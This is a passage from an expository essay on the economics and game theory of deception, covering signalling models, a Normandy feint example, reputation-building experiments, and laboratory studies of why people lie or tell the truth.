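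1. **Investors can't take reports at face value.** If they did, the first unit of inflation would cost her almost nothing and bring her 4. She would keep going until one more unit cost her 4, which happens when *m* = 4.
2. **Investors discount.** They can do this calculation as well as she can, so they subtract 4 from every report.
3. **An honest report now looks bad.** If she reports 100, they conclude that the firm really earned 96. She saves the 8 that inflating would have cost, but loses 4 × 4 = 16 through the share price.
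4. **She inflates, and fools nobody.** She reports 104, investors correctly infer 100, and she is 8 worse off than if they had been able to see the true figure.

The manager can't avoid this waste by announcing that this year's figure is honest, since a manager who had inflated hers would announce the same thing. Kartik calls such waste inescapable and compares it to the unproductive education in Spence's model. In Sobel's terms, it is a charade but not a bluff.

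### When being believed costs more than saying nothing

In the model of exaggeration by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, the sender loses more from lying when the penalty for lying is weaker, because she exaggerates much more. Exaggerating by *x* lowers her payoff by *kx*², where *k* is the strength of the penalty. She exaggerates by *b*/*k*, where *b* is her bias, so she loses *k*(*b*/*k*)² = *b*²/*k*. With a bias of 0.1, her loss is 0.01 when *k* is 1 and rises to 1 when *k* is 0.01.

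Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, finds something similar when each sender has a private reference point, such as a manager's accounting estimate, and faces a penalty that grows as her report moves further from it. As the penalty for a given distance shrinks towards zero, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver learns almost everything, because the reports become so inflated that differences between the private estimates hardly matter. But the sender's average penalty doesn't shrink to zero. Applied to the project budget, Bertomeu's formula puts it at 0.1, provided that nothing limits how large a report can be. The manager would then lose 0.11 on average, compared with 0.0408 under cheap talk and 0.0933 if she said nothing informative.

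A second version of the model shows who gains when the penalty for inflation rises. Suppose the true state and the error in the manager's estimate each have a standard deviation of 1, and her bias is also 1. Bertomeu's formulas, in which each player loses half the squared error, give these averages.

| | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The report tells the receiver nothing | 1.00 | 0.50 |
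| Cost of inflation 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.07 |
| Cost of inflation 2 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The receiver subtracts the bias completely, so it doesn't affect his loss. He prefers the lower cost because strict enforcement ties the report to the manager's estimate, including its errors. The manager prefers the higher cost because she then inflates her report less. These preferences are the opposite of what one would expect from a rule against manipulation, and they hold only when her bias is large. When it is small, both players prefer a low cost.

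### Running out of room to exaggerate

Many reports have a ceiling. For example, a project manager can't ask for more than the maximum budget. Kartik shows that a ceiling prevents full separation, in which every type of sender reveals herself, if telling the truth would be best for the sender when the receiver's response is set aside. To separate, each type has to claim more than the types below her, and eventually no higher claim is left. Low types exaggerate but still reveal themselves, while high types pool at the highest claim.

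Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, use this structure to ask when an attacker can deceive a target, for example by sending a drone false GPS signals. They call the low range "undeceivable" because the target works out the exact state there, and the high range "deceivable". When states run from 0 to 1, exaggeration reaches the ceiling at

$$\hat{x}=1-\frac{b}{k}\left(1-e^{-k/b}\right)$$

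Only the ratio of the lying cost *k* to the conflict of interest *b* matters. With *b* = 1/8 and *k* = 0.1, the limit is 0.3117, so the target can't learn the exact state if it is above that. If *k* is ten times *b*, the limit rises to 0.9. (The undeceivable range can stop a little short of the limit, because a sender who is nearly there may prefer to jump straight to the top.)

"Deceivable" doesn't mean that the deceiver benefits. In another of Zhang and Zhu's examples, *b* is still 1/8 but *k* is only 1/64, and the penalty for lying is so small that every sender claims that the state is 1. The wording of the claim reveals only whether the state is above or below 1/4. The sender's average loss from the target's errors, the conflict of interest and the lies themselves is about 0.057, compared with 0.016 if she could only tell the truth.

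### Evidence and detectors

The target in that example can also investigate. For each of the two ranges, an investigation indicates whether the state is in the upper or lower half, and it is right 90% of the time. Zhang and Zhu calculate that investigating cuts the target's expected cost from 0.04 to 0.02.

That figure assumes that the sender's messages stay the same, and I think—

though Zhang and Zhu don't examine this—that they wouldn't. Take a sender whose state is exactly 1/4, on the border between the two ranges. If she allows for what the investigation will probably show, she expects to lose 0.041 by giving the lower message and 0.023 by giving the higher one. She would switch to the higher message, and so would some senders just below her, so the target might save more or less than the example suggests.

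Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, give the receiver an imperfect lie detector. The sender is one of two types and always wants the receiver to guess her type wrong. She never fully reveals it, with or without the detector. But if the two types are about equally likely, she can't hide her type by always sending the same message either, because the receiver will base the guess on the detector's alarm.

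The detector can even let the sender mislead by telling the truth. Suppose it catches 90% of lies but also goes off for 20% of true statements. A receiver who trusts it will believe 10% of lies and reject 20% of true statements, so the sender misleads him more often by telling the truth. In the equilibrium that Zhang and colleagues find for this case, the sender mixes between truth and lies. A more sensitive detector is therefore not always a better deterrent if it also gives more false alarms.

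### Answering deception with deception

The opponent may also have private information. *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) models a drone, the evader, that flies to one of two harbours while a second drone, the pursuer, tries to end up close to it. The pursuer doesn't know which harbour the evader is heading for, and the evader doesn't know how manoeuvrable the pursuer is. Both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule as they watch each other move.

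In the simulations, posing as a fast pursuer helped a slow one identify the evader's target sooner and with less wavering, but a fast pursuer got no such benefit from posing as a slow one. Huang and Zhu don't report how the disguise affected the pursuer's costs, so this is weaker evidence than a gain in payoff would be.

In their results on planting false beliefs, the evader can feed the pursuer bad intelligence before the chase. The evader's cost falls as the pursuer's initial error grows if the pursuer never revises its beliefs, but rises slightly if the pursuer learns. When the pursuer initially gives the wrong harbour a probability below 0.35, its learning lowers both drones' costs.

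Two features of the model limit what we can conclude from this. At each step the drones plan as though their current beliefs will never change, so the evader doesn't consider how its next move will affect the pursuer's beliefs. Huang and Zhu also include a term in the evader's cost function that favors ambiguous routes, much like the surrogate scores for path planning, so some of its deception is built in.

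### Who gains from the remedies?

Whether an informed player would welcome a rule that keeps her honest depends on whether her opponent's doubt helps or hurts her. In the one-card poker game, such a rule would eliminate player 1's whole profit of 1/3 per hand. The project manager would welcome one, because a binding commitment to honesty raises her average payoff by 0.0308 and the director's by the same amount.

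She would choose honesty even if she could commit to any way of reporting, because her loss is the director's loss plus a fixed amount. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can also commit but would not choose honesty. In a business setting, Banerjee, Kim and Mangla (2017) study a manager who gains more from an investment when her employees also invest. They find that everyone's combined payoff can be higher when she reveals part of what she knows through cheap talk than when she commits to revealing all of it.

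The director could instead let the manager set the budget. She would choose *x* + 0.1 and lose nothing, and he would lose 0.01 instead of 0.0308. Kartik cites Wouter Dessein's result that, in this model, the director should delegate whenever cheap talk could have given him any information. If lying is costly enough, though, he does better to keep the decision and listen. Kartik finds that this holds when *k* is at least 1/4 and *b* is below 3/16.

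Verification deters lies through audits or penalties. At the extreme, the sender can stay silent but can't say anything false. Suppose used cars are worth anything from 0 to 10,000, and every seller can prove her car's value for free. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's car was average, sellers of better cars would prove their value. The remaining silent sellers would then have below-average cars, so buyers would offer them less, and the best of those sellers would prove their cars' value too. This continues until buyers take silence to mean that the car is worthless. Kartik notes that a sender with a large bias, who reveals nothing in cheap talk, reveals everything under these rules.

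Disclosure helps buyers who would otherwise choose badly. Its benefit to sellers is less clear. If buyers always pay what they expect a car to be worth, the average price is 5,000 with or without disclosure, and owners of good cars gain exactly what owners of bad ones lose. A seller who didn't yet know the quality of her car, and cared only about the average price, would have no reason to vote for the disclosure rule. She would have a reason if, without the rule, some good cars went unsold because their owners wouldn't accept an average price.

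Bertomeu compares cheap talk alone with cheap talk plus a costly numerical report. The combination does best when the two sides' interests differ moderately. When their interests are close enough, both sides prefer cheap talk alone.

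## What changes when the opponent reasons imperfectly?

An opponent in equilibrium doesn't know the informed player's type, but he knows her strategy. In a zero-sum game, this makes messages useless if they don't directly affect payoffs. If a defender could learn anything about an attacker's plans from her announcement, he would use it to raise his payoff, which would lower hers. She would do better with an uninformative announcement, so in equilibrium he ignores whatever she says.

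Real enemies don't always ignore each other's messages. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, and the Germans put too much of their defence there. It is odd that the Germans took any notice, since a fake army costs little relative to the stakes of an invasion. Crawford points out a second puzzle. An undefended Calais would have been a better place to land than an undefended Normandy, so if the Allies expected their trick to work, it is unclear why they didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais.

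### Sophisticated players among simple ones

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, answers both questions by assuming that some players reason in only a few steps. The attacker announces a target, and then both sides choose a site at the same time. The table shows the attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss, with *a* greater than 1 because Calais is the better prize.

| | He protects Normandy | He protects Calais |
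|---|---|---|
| She attacks Calais | *a* | 0 |
| She attacks Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Two rational players would ignore the announcement and randomize. The attacker would choose Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*) and expect a payoff of *a*/(1 + *a*), which is about 0.58 when *a* is 1.4.

Crawford's simple players form a chain. The simplest attacker tells the truth, and the simplest defender believes her. The next attacker expects a defender to believe her, so she lies. The next defender expects a lie, so he assumes the opposite of what he hears. The attacker after that expects this and tells the truth. However long the chain, every simple attacker is a truth-teller or a liar, and every simple defender is a believer or an inverter. All the simple attackers go to Calais because it is worth more and each thinks she can get the defender to leave it open.

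The rest of the players are sophisticated. They know how common each type is and choose best replies to the whole mixture, including other sophisticated players.

Suppose *a* is 1.4 and the shares are as follows:

- **Attackers:** 60% liars, 20% truth-tellers and 20% sophisticated
- **Defenders:** 45% believers, 15% inverters and 40% sophisticated

A sophisticated defender who hears "Normandy" protects Calais, because only liars say "Normandy". If he hears "Calais", the attacker is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or a sophisticated player, who will attack Normandy. Either choice is then wrong half the time, but he loses 1 if he wrongly protects Calais and 1.4 if he wrongly protects Normandy. He therefore protects Calais whatever he hears. The sophisticated attacker then has four options.

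| She announces | She attacks | She succeeds against | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated defenders | 0.85 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers | 0.63 |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated defenders | 0.55 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters | 0.21 |

The attacker's best plan is to feint at Calais and attack Normandy, as the Allies did. Attacking Calais would give her a higher payoff against each defender who believed her lie, but a sophisticated defender would never leave Calais undefended.

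When believers outnumber inverters, the sophisticated players use these pure strategies if

$$a\,r_b+r_i<1\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_s<a\,s_t$$

where *r<sub>b</sub>* and *r<sub>i</sub>* are the shares of believers and inverters among defenders, and *s<sub>s</sub>* and *s<sub>t</sub>* are the shares of sophisticated players and truth-tellers among attackers. The first condition makes a landing in Normandy the more profitable plan. The second makes a sophisticated defender who hears "Calais" more worried about truth-tellers than about attackers like her. An earlier presentation of the model, Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, works out what this means when *a* is 1.4, believers are three times as common as inverters, and liars are three times as common as truth-tellers. The pattern holds as long as fewer than 58% of defenders are believers and fewer than 26% of attackers are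 sophisticated. With more believers than that, a sophisticated attacker would feint at Normandy and attack Calais, which Crawford thinks may be less realistic.

If sophisticated players are common enough in both roles, they have to mix strategies. Their mixing cancels any gain from fooling the simple players, and every type earns what it would have earned in the original game.

In the example, a believer loses an average of 1.04 and a sophisticated defender only 0.2, compared with 0.58 when both players are rational. The sophisticated defender loses every time he meets a sophisticated attacker, but she hasn't fooled him. Hearing "Calais" raises his estimate of the chance of an attack on Normandy from 20% to 50%, which is closer to the truth. He still protects Calais because he would lose more from a mistake there. On this reading, the Germans could have suspected the truth and still have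 been right to keep their defences at Calais.

Nobody knows the shares of simple players in 1944, and Crawford acknowledges that the real history was much more complex. Feints can also arise without simple players if the defender has only noisy information about the attacker's forces. Hendricks and McAfee model this case, but they treat the two sites as interchangeable, so their model can't explain why the feint was at Calais.

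There is better evidence that people reason in a few steps. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it. The receiver did best by choosing the number the sender saw, but in one version the sender wanted him to choose a number 2 higher. The only equilibrium in that version is babbling, where the messages carry no information and the receiver always chooses 3. The senders did exaggerate, but their messages still carried information, and the receivers believed them more than they should have. Much of the behaviour matched one, two or three steps of reasoning that start from an honest sender and a trusting receiver.

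### True averages and false conclusions

Crawford's believers and inverters follow fixed rules. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) instead studies a player who makes the best use of what he knows, but knows only how others behave on average across several situations.

Suppose half of all people are honest and always look others in the eye. The other half are manipulative and do so only when they have something to gain, which is in a fifth of their encounters. Someone who lumps all encounters together will think that a person who looks him in the eye is honest with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 5/6. But when manipulators have something to gain, everyone looks him in the eye, so the right probability is 1/2. His estimate is accurate on average across all encounters, but not for these. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the tendency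 to overlook the situation when judging a person.

Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, gives a general definition. If a player lumps together a group α of situations, he expects the same behaviour in all of them, namely the true average

$$\beta(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_{h\in\alpha}P(h)\,\sigma(h)}{\sum_{h\in\alpha}P(h)}$$

where σ(*h*) is what others really do in situation *h* and *P*(*h*) is how often that situation arises. Common situations therefore dominate what he expects in rare ones. In equilibrium, everyone makes a best reply to expectations of this kind.

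Ettinger and Jehiel's main example is a two-player zero-sum game played twice. The table shows what the column player pays the row player in each round.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 7 |
| B | 5.5 | 0 |

If both players are fully rational, the row player chooses U with probability 7/9 and D with probability 2/9 in each round, and never chooses B. The column player chooses L with probability 4/9. The row player earns an average of 35/9 per round, or 70/9 (about 7.8) in total, and would gain nothing by misleading the column player.

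Now suppose the row player is equally likely to be rational or simple. The simple type knows how often the column player chooses L and R and how often each type of row player chooses each row, but only for the two rounds combined. The following strategies are then an equilibrium.

- **Simple row player:** U in both rounds.
- **Rational row player:** U in the first round, then D. (If she hadn't started with U, she would play U in the second round.)
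- **Column player:** L in the first round. In the second, R if he has seen U, and L otherwise.

Each choice is a best reply to what the player believes:

1. **The simple row player.** Over the two rounds, the column player chooses L and R equally often. She therefore expects 4 from U, 3.5 from D and 2.75 from B.
2. **The column player in the first round.** He knows that the simple type always plays U and that the rational type plays U half the time. He therefore expects U with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4. He expects to lose 3.75 with L and 4 with R.
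3. **The column player after U.** By Bayes' rule, he gives the simple type a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3. He now expects U with probability 5/6, so he expects to lose about 4.2 with L and 3.7 with R.
4. **The column player after D or B.** He takes her for the rational type and expects U and D equally often. He expects to lose 2.5 with L and 5 with R.
5. **The rational row player.** She understands all this. U followed by D earns her 5 + 7 = 12. If she starts with B, the most she can earn is 5.5 + 5.5 = 11, and if she starts with D, it is 0 + 5.5 = 5.5.

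The rational row player gives up half a unit in the first round by choosing U instead of B, and gains 1.5 in the second. The simple type earns 5 + 3 = 8, which is also above 70/9. The column player loses an average of 10 and makes the wrong choice in both rounds. In the first round he always faces U, so he would have lost 3 instead of 5 by choosing R. In the second he faces U and D equally often, so he would have lost an average of 2.5 instead of 5 by choosing L.

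The opponent mistakenly treats U as evidence of a simple player, even though both types always start with it. A Bayesian opponent who knew the strategies would keep his belief at 1/2, but this one always moves to 2/3, so his average posterior no longer equals the prior.

### Twenty messages and one that matters most

During the Second World War, the Germans took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending Moscow accurate information through it. Presumably they wanted Moscow to trust the network when they sent an important lie. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested this tactic in a laboratory.

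A sender and a receiver played together for 20 periods. Each period, the sender saw a new number, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and reported it truthfully or falsely. The receiver then chose any number between 0 and 1, earning more the closer it was to the true number, which he learned after each period. A human sender earned the square of the receiver's error. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. A fifth of the senders were machines that always reported the true number, and the experimenters told receivers only that human senders lied half the time on average.

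The deceptive tactic is to tell the truth for four periods and lie in the fifth. In sequential equilibrium, which is closely related to perfect Bayesian equilibrium, human senders should use it only 13.7% of the time. If more of them did, receivers would trust the early messages, which would cost the senders money, and they would distrust the fifth. In the experiment, about 28% of human senders used it.

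It also earned them more than other tactics, whereas in equilibrium it should have earned the same. The likely reason is how receivers interpreted honesty. A receiver who assumes that a human has a 50% chance of lying in each period will be 80% sure, after four true messages, that he is dealing with a machine, so he expects a lie in the fifth period with a probability of only 10%. The table compares a sender's earnings over the first five periods, calculated from the rules of the experiment.

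| | She lies in the first period | She tells the truth four times, then lies |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver reasons as in equilibrium | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Receiver assumes a human lies half the time in every period | 2.36 | 4.41 |

Real receivers were too trusting in the fifth period. Suppose 28% of human senders lied in that period after sending four true messages. In 100 games, there would be about 22 such liars and 20 machines. If we leave aside any humans who told the truth all five times, a receiver should have thought a lie slightly more likely than not.

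Equilibrium also predicts that the tactic will become more common, at 18%, if the fifth period counts ten times as much, and less common, at 7.5%, if only a tenth of senders are machines. Its actual frequency hardly changed in either case. Ettinger and Jehiel can account for the results by assuming that three quarters of players on each side reason coarsely. In their model, the rational quarter of human senders always use the tactic, while the others lie at random and follow it by accident one time in 32, which gives a total frequency of about 27%. The match is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the three-quarters figure to fit the data.

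### Overestimating what the other side knows

An opponent can also misjudge how much the deceiver knows about him. *Projection Equilibrium* (Madarász, 2013) models people who exaggerate the chance that others share their private information. In one application, an adviser gains by calling an asset good, and each investor privately knows her cost of checking his claim. An investor with a low cost assumes that the adviser probably knows this and wouldn't risk lying to her, so she trusts him too much. An investor with a high cost trusts him too little. If the adviser's incentive to exaggerate is strong enough, though, he lies more often than any investor expects, except those who would never check. Investors then overvalue the asset on average, which can't happen when everyone uses Bayes' rule correctly. This makes it worthwhile for the asset's seller to pay the adviser to recommend it once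 the market is large enough. The seller would never do so if investors were rational, because persuasion wouldn't raise their average belief.

### Do these gains last?

Opponents may learn from their losses. Crawford remarks that even very simple learners can learn to play an equilibrium if the game is repeated enough times under unchanging conditions. In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, telling receivers what human senders wanted made little difference the first two times people played, but some learning appeared after that.

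The column player's mistake could last longer because it matches his records. He believes the rational row player chooses U half the time, and over the two rounds she does. He would find the error only if he kept separate records for each round. Jehiel argues that people in complex environments meet too many situations to gather enough evidence about each one, so they have to pool their data. This argument is more convincing for a large market than for a game with two rounds. In this theory, the modeller also usually assumes how people pool their data, and so decides which mistakes are possible.

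Crawford suggests that simple players wouldn't die out completely, even though sophisticated players exploit them. Sophisticated players do better while they are rare, so they should become more common. Once there are enough of them, they have to mix their strategies, and all types earn the same. Simple players can then survive, but nobody gains from exploiting them any more.

An observer that learns also makes it harder for planners to mislead by a fixed method. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* tests an agent on 400 journeys across a grid with five possible goals. The observer, a neural network trained beforehand on honest routes, sees roughly the first half of each route and predicts the goal. It then receives the whole route and the true goal, and updates its predictions.

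A planner that repeated much the same ambiguous route misled the observer well at first, because the observer's network had been exposed to little deception. As the network learned the pattern, the planner gradually lost this advantage. A second planner adjusted its routes after every journey, but it was always responding to the observer's previous predictions, and it also became less effective. The planner proposed in the paper adjusts its starting strategy every two journeys, based on how the observer is likely to learn. It kept the observer's probability for the true goal lowest throughout, though its routes were slightly longer.

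A further test added pirates who headed for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. As the observer gained experience, the agent was caught more often whichever planner it used, but the rate rose most slowly with the new planner. This result is more useful for judging whether deception benefits the agent, because being caught is a real loss. However, the new planner maximises a proxy score for deception, based on how unsure the observer is of the goal.

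A player can avoid this race by using an equilibrium strategy. In the one-card poker game, a player who bluffs on a third of her black cards has an expected payoff of 1/3 per hand, even if her opponent has worked out exactly how often she bluffs.

### Deception that needs a mistake

Unlike the poker player's bluffs, the row player's trick in Ettinger and Jehiel's game works only if her opponent doesn't understand it. If the column player keeps to his strategy, she earns 12 by posing as the simple type and at most 11 by playing B, which reveals that she isn't. But if he understood how both types play, he would play R and then L, and she would earn only 3 + 0 = 3, far less than the 70/9 she could have guaranteed by mixing.

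A deception can therefore raise the player's payoff against her current opponent and still depend entirely on his mistake. Only the comparison with an opponent who adapts shows this.

Comparing the row player's payoff with the full-information value of 70/9 also overstates the gain from deception. Her type doesn't affect the payoffs, so hiding it would be worth nothing between rational players. She earns about 4.2 more than 70/9, all because of the column player's errors. Only 1 of that 4.2 comes from misleading him about her type, since she could have earned 11 without posing as simple.

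The row player uses her trick only because it raises her payoff, but it isn't purposeful deception in Pan and colleagues' sense because it doesn't arise in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It does count as deception by the strict standard of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, because the column player's belief of 2/3 is false.

Whether she should try the trick depends on how likely he is to see through it. If she follows her plan to the end, she expects 12 from an opponent who is fooled and 3 from one who isn't, so the plan gives her more than 70/9 on average as long as the chance that he understands it is below about 47%. She can reduce the risk by watching his first move. If he plays R, she learns that he isn't the opponent she planned for, and she can mix in the second round and still earn an average of about 6.9 in total. But an opponent who expected her to be watching could play L first,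 as though she had fooled him, and then play L again when she chose D, which would give her 5 in the first round and nothing in the second.

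## Do people deceive only when it pays?

In the equilibrium models, players mislead an opponent whenever doing so raises their payoff, and only then. If the payoff is money, real people don't always behave this way. Some tell the truth when a lie would earn them more, and some give up money to mislead a person they want to hurt.

### What the liar gains and what the other person loses

The best-known experiment on this is in Uri Gneezy's *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005). A sender knows how much options A and B would pay each player. She tells the receiver that one of them will earn him more money, and he then picks an option without ever seeing the amounts. Option A always pays him more and option B always pays her more, so telling him that B will earn him more is a lie.

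*Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) gives the payoffs and results. The last column comes from a separate test in which the sender chose an option herself and didn't have to lie.

| | A pays (sender, receiver) | B pays (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied | Chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| Treatment 2 | $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
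| Treatment 3 | $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 91% |

About 80% of receivers followed the advice, and senders expected roughly that. A lie was therefore worth an average of 60 cents to the sender in the first two treatments (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1) and $6 in the third. A sender who cared only about money would have lied every time, but 48% of senders in the third treatment told the truth, giving up an average of $6 each.

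The first two treatments differed only in the harm to the receiver. When his average loss from a lie rose from 60 cents to $6, the share of liars fell by half. The third treatment kept the harm at $6 but raised the sender's gain, and the share of liars tripled. So senders weighed their own gain against the receiver's loss.

Concern for the receiver can't explain all of the honesty, though. When senders could pick an option directly, Gneezy gave their choice an 80% chance of taking effect, to match the chance that a receiver would follow a message. Picking the selfish option therefore had about the same consequences as lying, yet far more people picked it than lied, with a difference of 39 percentage points in the third treatment. Gneezy concluded that people also dislike lying itself.

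Unlike in a standard Bayesian game, the receiver here has no agreed prior over the payoffs and doesn't even know whether his interests conflict with the sender's. There is therefore no equilibrium rate of lying to compare with the 36%, 17% and 52%. The experiment measures what senders want, given that most receivers will believe them.

### Telling the truth in order to be disbelieved

A sender who wants the receiver to choose B should tell the truth if she expects him to do the opposite of what she recommends. In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007) repeated Gneezy's experiment in Germany with 285 pairs of players and the same payoffs in euros. He also asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose.

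| Message and expectation | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and expects him to believe it | 41% | 33% | 56% |
| Tells the truth and expects him to disbelieve it | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| Tells the truth and expects him to believe it | 31% | 36% | 9% |
| Lies and expects him to disbelieve it | 2% | 2% | 3% |

More than half of the senders lied in the third treatment, and most of the others told the truth while expecting the receiver to reject it. Only 9% told the truth and expected the receiver to benefit.

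These answers alone don't prove an intention to deceive, because a sender might tell the truth on principle and still expect the receiver not to believe her. Sutter therefore repeated the experiment with teams of two or three people and filmed the sender teams' discussions. Of the 68 sender teams, 52 sent the true message, and 37 of those expected the receivers to choose B anyway. In 34 of the 37 discussions, team members argued that telling the truth would earn them more because the other team wouldn't believe it. The other three teams wanted to avoid lying.

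Telling the truth in order to mislead usually failed when individuals tried it. In the third treatment, 74% of receivers followed the message, so telling the truth earned an average of €7.60, while lying would have earned €12.40. These senders meant to profit from misleading the receiver, but they wrongly expected to be disbelieved and earned €4.80 less on average than they would have by lying. Anyone who looked only at the messages and earnings would have taken them for honest people giving up money to tell the truth.

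Some of Gneezy's truth-tellers may have had the same idea, but only about a fifth of his senders expected the receiver to ignore their advice, so it can't explain all of the 48% who told the truth in his third treatment.

People can also tell the truth because they think it will get them what they want, even if they have no objection to lying. *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) finds that people wrongly believe the truth is more persuasive than a lie. Sutter's selfish team members also told the truth because they misjudged their audience, but they expected not to be believed. The money that honest senders give up is therefore an unreliable measure of how much they value honesty.

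### How much profit do people leave?

In a simpler task, each participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, and a higher report earns more money. Nobody can check the report, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone. Researchers can't tell which participants lied, but they can compare the distribution of reports with what honest rolls would produce.

In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each spot on the die paid $1, honest reports would average $3.50 and reports of all sixes would average $6, so a group that took a quarter of the available gain would average about $4.13. Abeler and his co-authors tested many explanations against the data and concluded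 that people want both to be honest and to appear honest.

*Dishonesty under scrutiny* (van de Ven and Villeval, 2015) seems to conflict with the second motive. It added an observer to Gneezy's game and found that neither revealing the sender's identity to the observer nor the option of exposing the lie to the receiver affected lying. But the observer's interests matched the sender's, so senders may not have expected disapproval. In the die task, no opponent acts on a false belief, and a false report takes money only from the researcher's budget. The task therefore shows that people dislike making false reports, but not whether they dislike misleading someone.

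### Disliking lies and disliking deception

Sutter's truth-tellers tried to deceive without lying, so a person may dislike one without disliking the other. The two are hard to separate in an experiment because whether a sender is trying to deceive depends on what she thinks the receiver will believe, which researchers can't observe. They can ask her, as Sutter did, but she may not answer accurately.

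In *Deception Aversion*, Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo designed a game to test whether people dislike creating inaccurate beliefs. They show theoretically that a sender's choices can reveal whether she does, with very few assumptions about what she expects the receiver to think and no need to ask her. They then ran the game in a laboratory and found strong support for an aversion to deceiving, as distinct from the aversion to lying that many earlier experiments had found.

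In games without statements, a dislike of false words wouldn't stop anyone from raising on a black card or putting resources on a decoy, but a dislike of creating false beliefs might. If it does, an equilibrium calculated from money alone would predict too much deception. That aversion evidently doesn't always dominate, because human senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment used the deceptive tactic about twice as often as equilibrium predicted.

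### Lies that help and lies that cost

In Gneezy's experiment, the only lies senders could tell helped themselves and hurt the receiver. The review *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* uses names for all four combinations of gain and loss for the sender and receiver.

| | The other person gains | The other person loses |
|---|---|---|
| **The liar gains** | Pareto white lie | Selfish black lie |
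| **The liar loses** | Altruistic white lie | Spiteful black lie |

Erat and Gneezy (2012) tested both kinds of white lie in *White Lies*. Many people wouldn't tell even a lie that benefited both players. Neither greed nor concern for the receiver could explain their refusal, so Erat and Gneezy attribute it to a pure aversion to lying. Yet some participants told lies that cost them a little money and helped the other player a lot. These participants didn't profit, but they had an obvious reason to lie, as does the doctor who hides a painful diagnosis.

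Spiteful lies come closer to deception for its own sake, since the liar gives up money and nobody gains. *Deception and reciprocity* describes an experiment with 560 people at the University of Nottingham that gave them a reason to be spiteful. In the first stage, player A had 10 tokens and could send any even number of them to player B, and the experimenters tripled whatever A sent. In the second stage, B saw the roll of a die and told A what it was, truthfully or not. A then guessed the number. A correct guess earned both players 10 tokens. A wrong guess earned A 4 tokens and B either 12 or 9, depending on the version. In the 9-token version, a lie that A believed therefore cost B one token and A six.

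Using a die makes it harder to deceive by telling the truth. With only two messages, as in Gneezy's game, a receiver who rejects a lie must choose the truth. With six numbers, a player who rejects a false one still has only one chance in five of picking the right one, if she chooses at random among the rest. Let *f* be the chance that A believes the message. A lie then leads to a wrong guess with probability

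$$f+\tfrac45(1-f)$$

while the truth does so with probability 1 − *f*. The truth is the better way to mislead A only if *f* is below 1/6, compared with 1/2 in Gneezy's game. In fact, 72% of A players followed the message.

The experimenters asked each B player what she would report for every amount that A might have sent. In the 9-token version, 56.3% lied if A had sent nothing, and hardly anyone lied if A had been generous. In another version, a random draw set the first-stage split, so A wasn't to blame for it, and only 15.2% of B players lied after receiving nothing. So most spiteful liars were punishing an unkind choice, not just reacting to having less money.

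A couldn't learn anything from the punishment. She saw only her own earnings and never learned what the two outcomes were worth, so she couldn't know that a lie had cost her six tokens. The game ended there, so B couldn't hope for better treatment later and gained only the satisfaction of reducing A's earnings.

But even these people may not have cared about deceiving A. In another version, B could choose the outcome in which she got 9 tokens and A got 4 without lying. About as many B players chose that outcome as lied to get it. The liars seem to have wanted A to lose money, and lying was a way to bring that about.

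Lying did matter to people in the 12-token version, where they profited from it. When A had sent nothing, 80.9% of B players lied, while 93.5% chose the selfish outcome when they could choose it directly. When A had sent everything, the figures were 17% and 28.3%. The economists Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik had suggested that some people never lie and all the others lie whenever they prefer the result. If so, liars should be a constant fraction of the number who choose the same outcome directly. Instead, that fraction fell from about 87% after an unkind choice to 60% after a kind one. People apparently find it harder to lie to somebody who has treated them well.

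Oddly, people were reluctant to lie except when the lie cost them money. One possible reason is that a profitable lie makes a person look greedy, even to herself, whereas she can regard a lie that loses her money as justice.

Without a grievance, spite is less common but can be severe. *Spiteful behavior is 'extreme', according to study* (2012) covers an auction experiment by Erik Kimbrough and Philipp Reiss in which 48 students could raise the price that others paid, at no cost to themselves. Many did not, but those who did consistently imposed the maximum harm. In *A behavioral measure for spite* (2026), more than half of the participants chose at least once to harm someone they disliked at a cost to themselves, though the money was hypothetical. Neither experiment involved lying, so they are evidence about the wish to harm rather than to deceive.

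### Can payoffs explain any deception?

Economists don't have to measure payoffs in money. Suppose a B player in the Nottingham experiment values her own tokens at 1 each and loses α for every token that A receives. She prefers the spiteful outcome if

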